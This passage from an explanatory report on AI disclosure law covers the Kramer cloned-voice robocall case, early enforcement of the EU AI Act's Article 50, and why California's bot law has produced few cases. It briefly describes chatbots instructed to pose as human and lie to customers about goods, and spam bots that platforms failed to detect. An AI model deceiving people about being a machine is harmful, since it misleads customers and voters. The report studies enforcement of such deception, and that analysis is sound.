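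Kramer would have broken the same rule if he had hired an impressionist and used the same false number. Using the cloned voice with his own number would not have broken it, though he could still have needed the voters' consent under the federal rules on artificial voices. The FCC did not confirm that those rules cover cloned voices until February 2024, after the calls. Disclosing that the voice was artificial would have exposed the impersonation but left the number false.

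New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The authority that succeeded against him had to prove that a phone number was false, which is much easier than proving how a false voice affected voters.

### Europe's first four months

By early December 2026, paragraph 1 of Article 50 had applied for only four months, and the visible steps had been guidance from the Commission and from national regulators such as Slovenia's AKOS. A fine by then would have been unusually quick, because an authority has to gather evidence, ask the provider for its documents and hear its defence before it decides. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, campaigners complained about Google within days, but the French regulator did not impose the first large fine until January 2019. At the same pace, the first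 large fine under Article 50 would come in about April 2027.

Many member states also missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their enforcement authorities. Italy passed a law that September giving the work to its national digital and cybersecurity agencies. Ireland divided it among existing regulators, and Spain had already set up a dedicated AI agency. In a country that hasn't finished assigning this work, a customer who spots an undisclosed chatbot may have a right to complain but no office ready to receive the complaint.

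### Why there are so few cases

Narrow definitions can partly explain why California has seen so little enforcement. The bot law's intent conditions leave out most shop chatbots, and the cases against Character.AI and OpenAI wouldn't fall under it. But the law covers a spam account that poses as a satisfied customer to sell fake handbags. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) uses a spam Twitter account as its example of a bot. The Assembly privacy committee reported that Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024. If one in 10,000 of those had lied to a Californian to make a sale, there would have been 140,000 possible defendants in three months.

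For spam accounts, the difficulty of detection is a better explanation. The committee cites researchers who built bots on models such as ChatGPT and found that social media platforms neither detected nor removed them. Even when a platform catches a bot, a prosecutor has to find out who runs it, and that person may live abroad. Perkins Coie adds that the law protects only people in California, and it is often difficult or impossible to tell where someone online is.

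Detection is much easier when a known company runs the chatbot. Pennsylvania's investigator needed a free account and a few questions. A company can make detection harder by instructing its software to lie, since the transcript will look like a conversation with a person, but the attorney general can demand the company's records. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that California's attorney general also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". If detection has been the main obstacle, cases should become more common once they start work.

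Companies may also be complying because notice costs little. The Assembly committee considered an opening message or a banner simple to program, and noted that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama identify themselves before use. It called this the industry standard, but cited a business advice column in Forbes rather than a count of chatbots. Notice costs a seller more if it drives away customers, as the sales-call experiment suggests it can.

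Lawyers' advice may have led businesses to post notices that the law never required. Rubin and colleagues wrote that people had generally read the rule on sales as covering any customer service bot, which is far broader than the text. A shop that followed that reading would add a notice to be safe, while one that followed Schwartz's reading, under which retail websites were exempt, would have seen no reason to.

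A fourth explanation is that the rewards for bringing a case are small. A customer can recover her $400, a prosecutor has to make a difficult argument about intent to win $2,500 a violation, and the legislature budgeted for less than one lawyer. Taylor's wiretapping claim suggests that people will sue over AI phone assistants when a statute makes suing worthwhile.

An audit could help separate these explanations. Suppose investigators opened chat windows at 500 shops, and the shops' records showed that software ran 400 of the chats. If 380 of those 400 displayed a clear notice, compliance would explain most of the missing cases. To find out whether the law caused the compliance, the investigators could repeat the test in a state without a disclosure law.

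If only 100 displayed a notice, investigators would have to read what the other 300 told customers. If nearly all of those had told the truth about their furniture, the bot law's conditions would explain the lack of cases. If 60 had pretended to be human in order to lie about the goods, violations would be common, and enforcers would be either missing them or choosing not to pursue them. Investigators could tell which from the attorney general's complaint files. Many complaints closed for lack of time would suggest that enforcement was a low priority, while very few complaints would suggest that customers never realised they had been talking to a machine.

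From January 2027, AB 1609 will apply to the customer service chatbots of California's largest retailers, with its own penalties and no need to prove intent. If prosecutors soon bring cases under it over the same chat windows that have drawn no cases under the bot law since 2019, then neither good compliance nor difficulty of detection can have been the main reason for the lack of cases.
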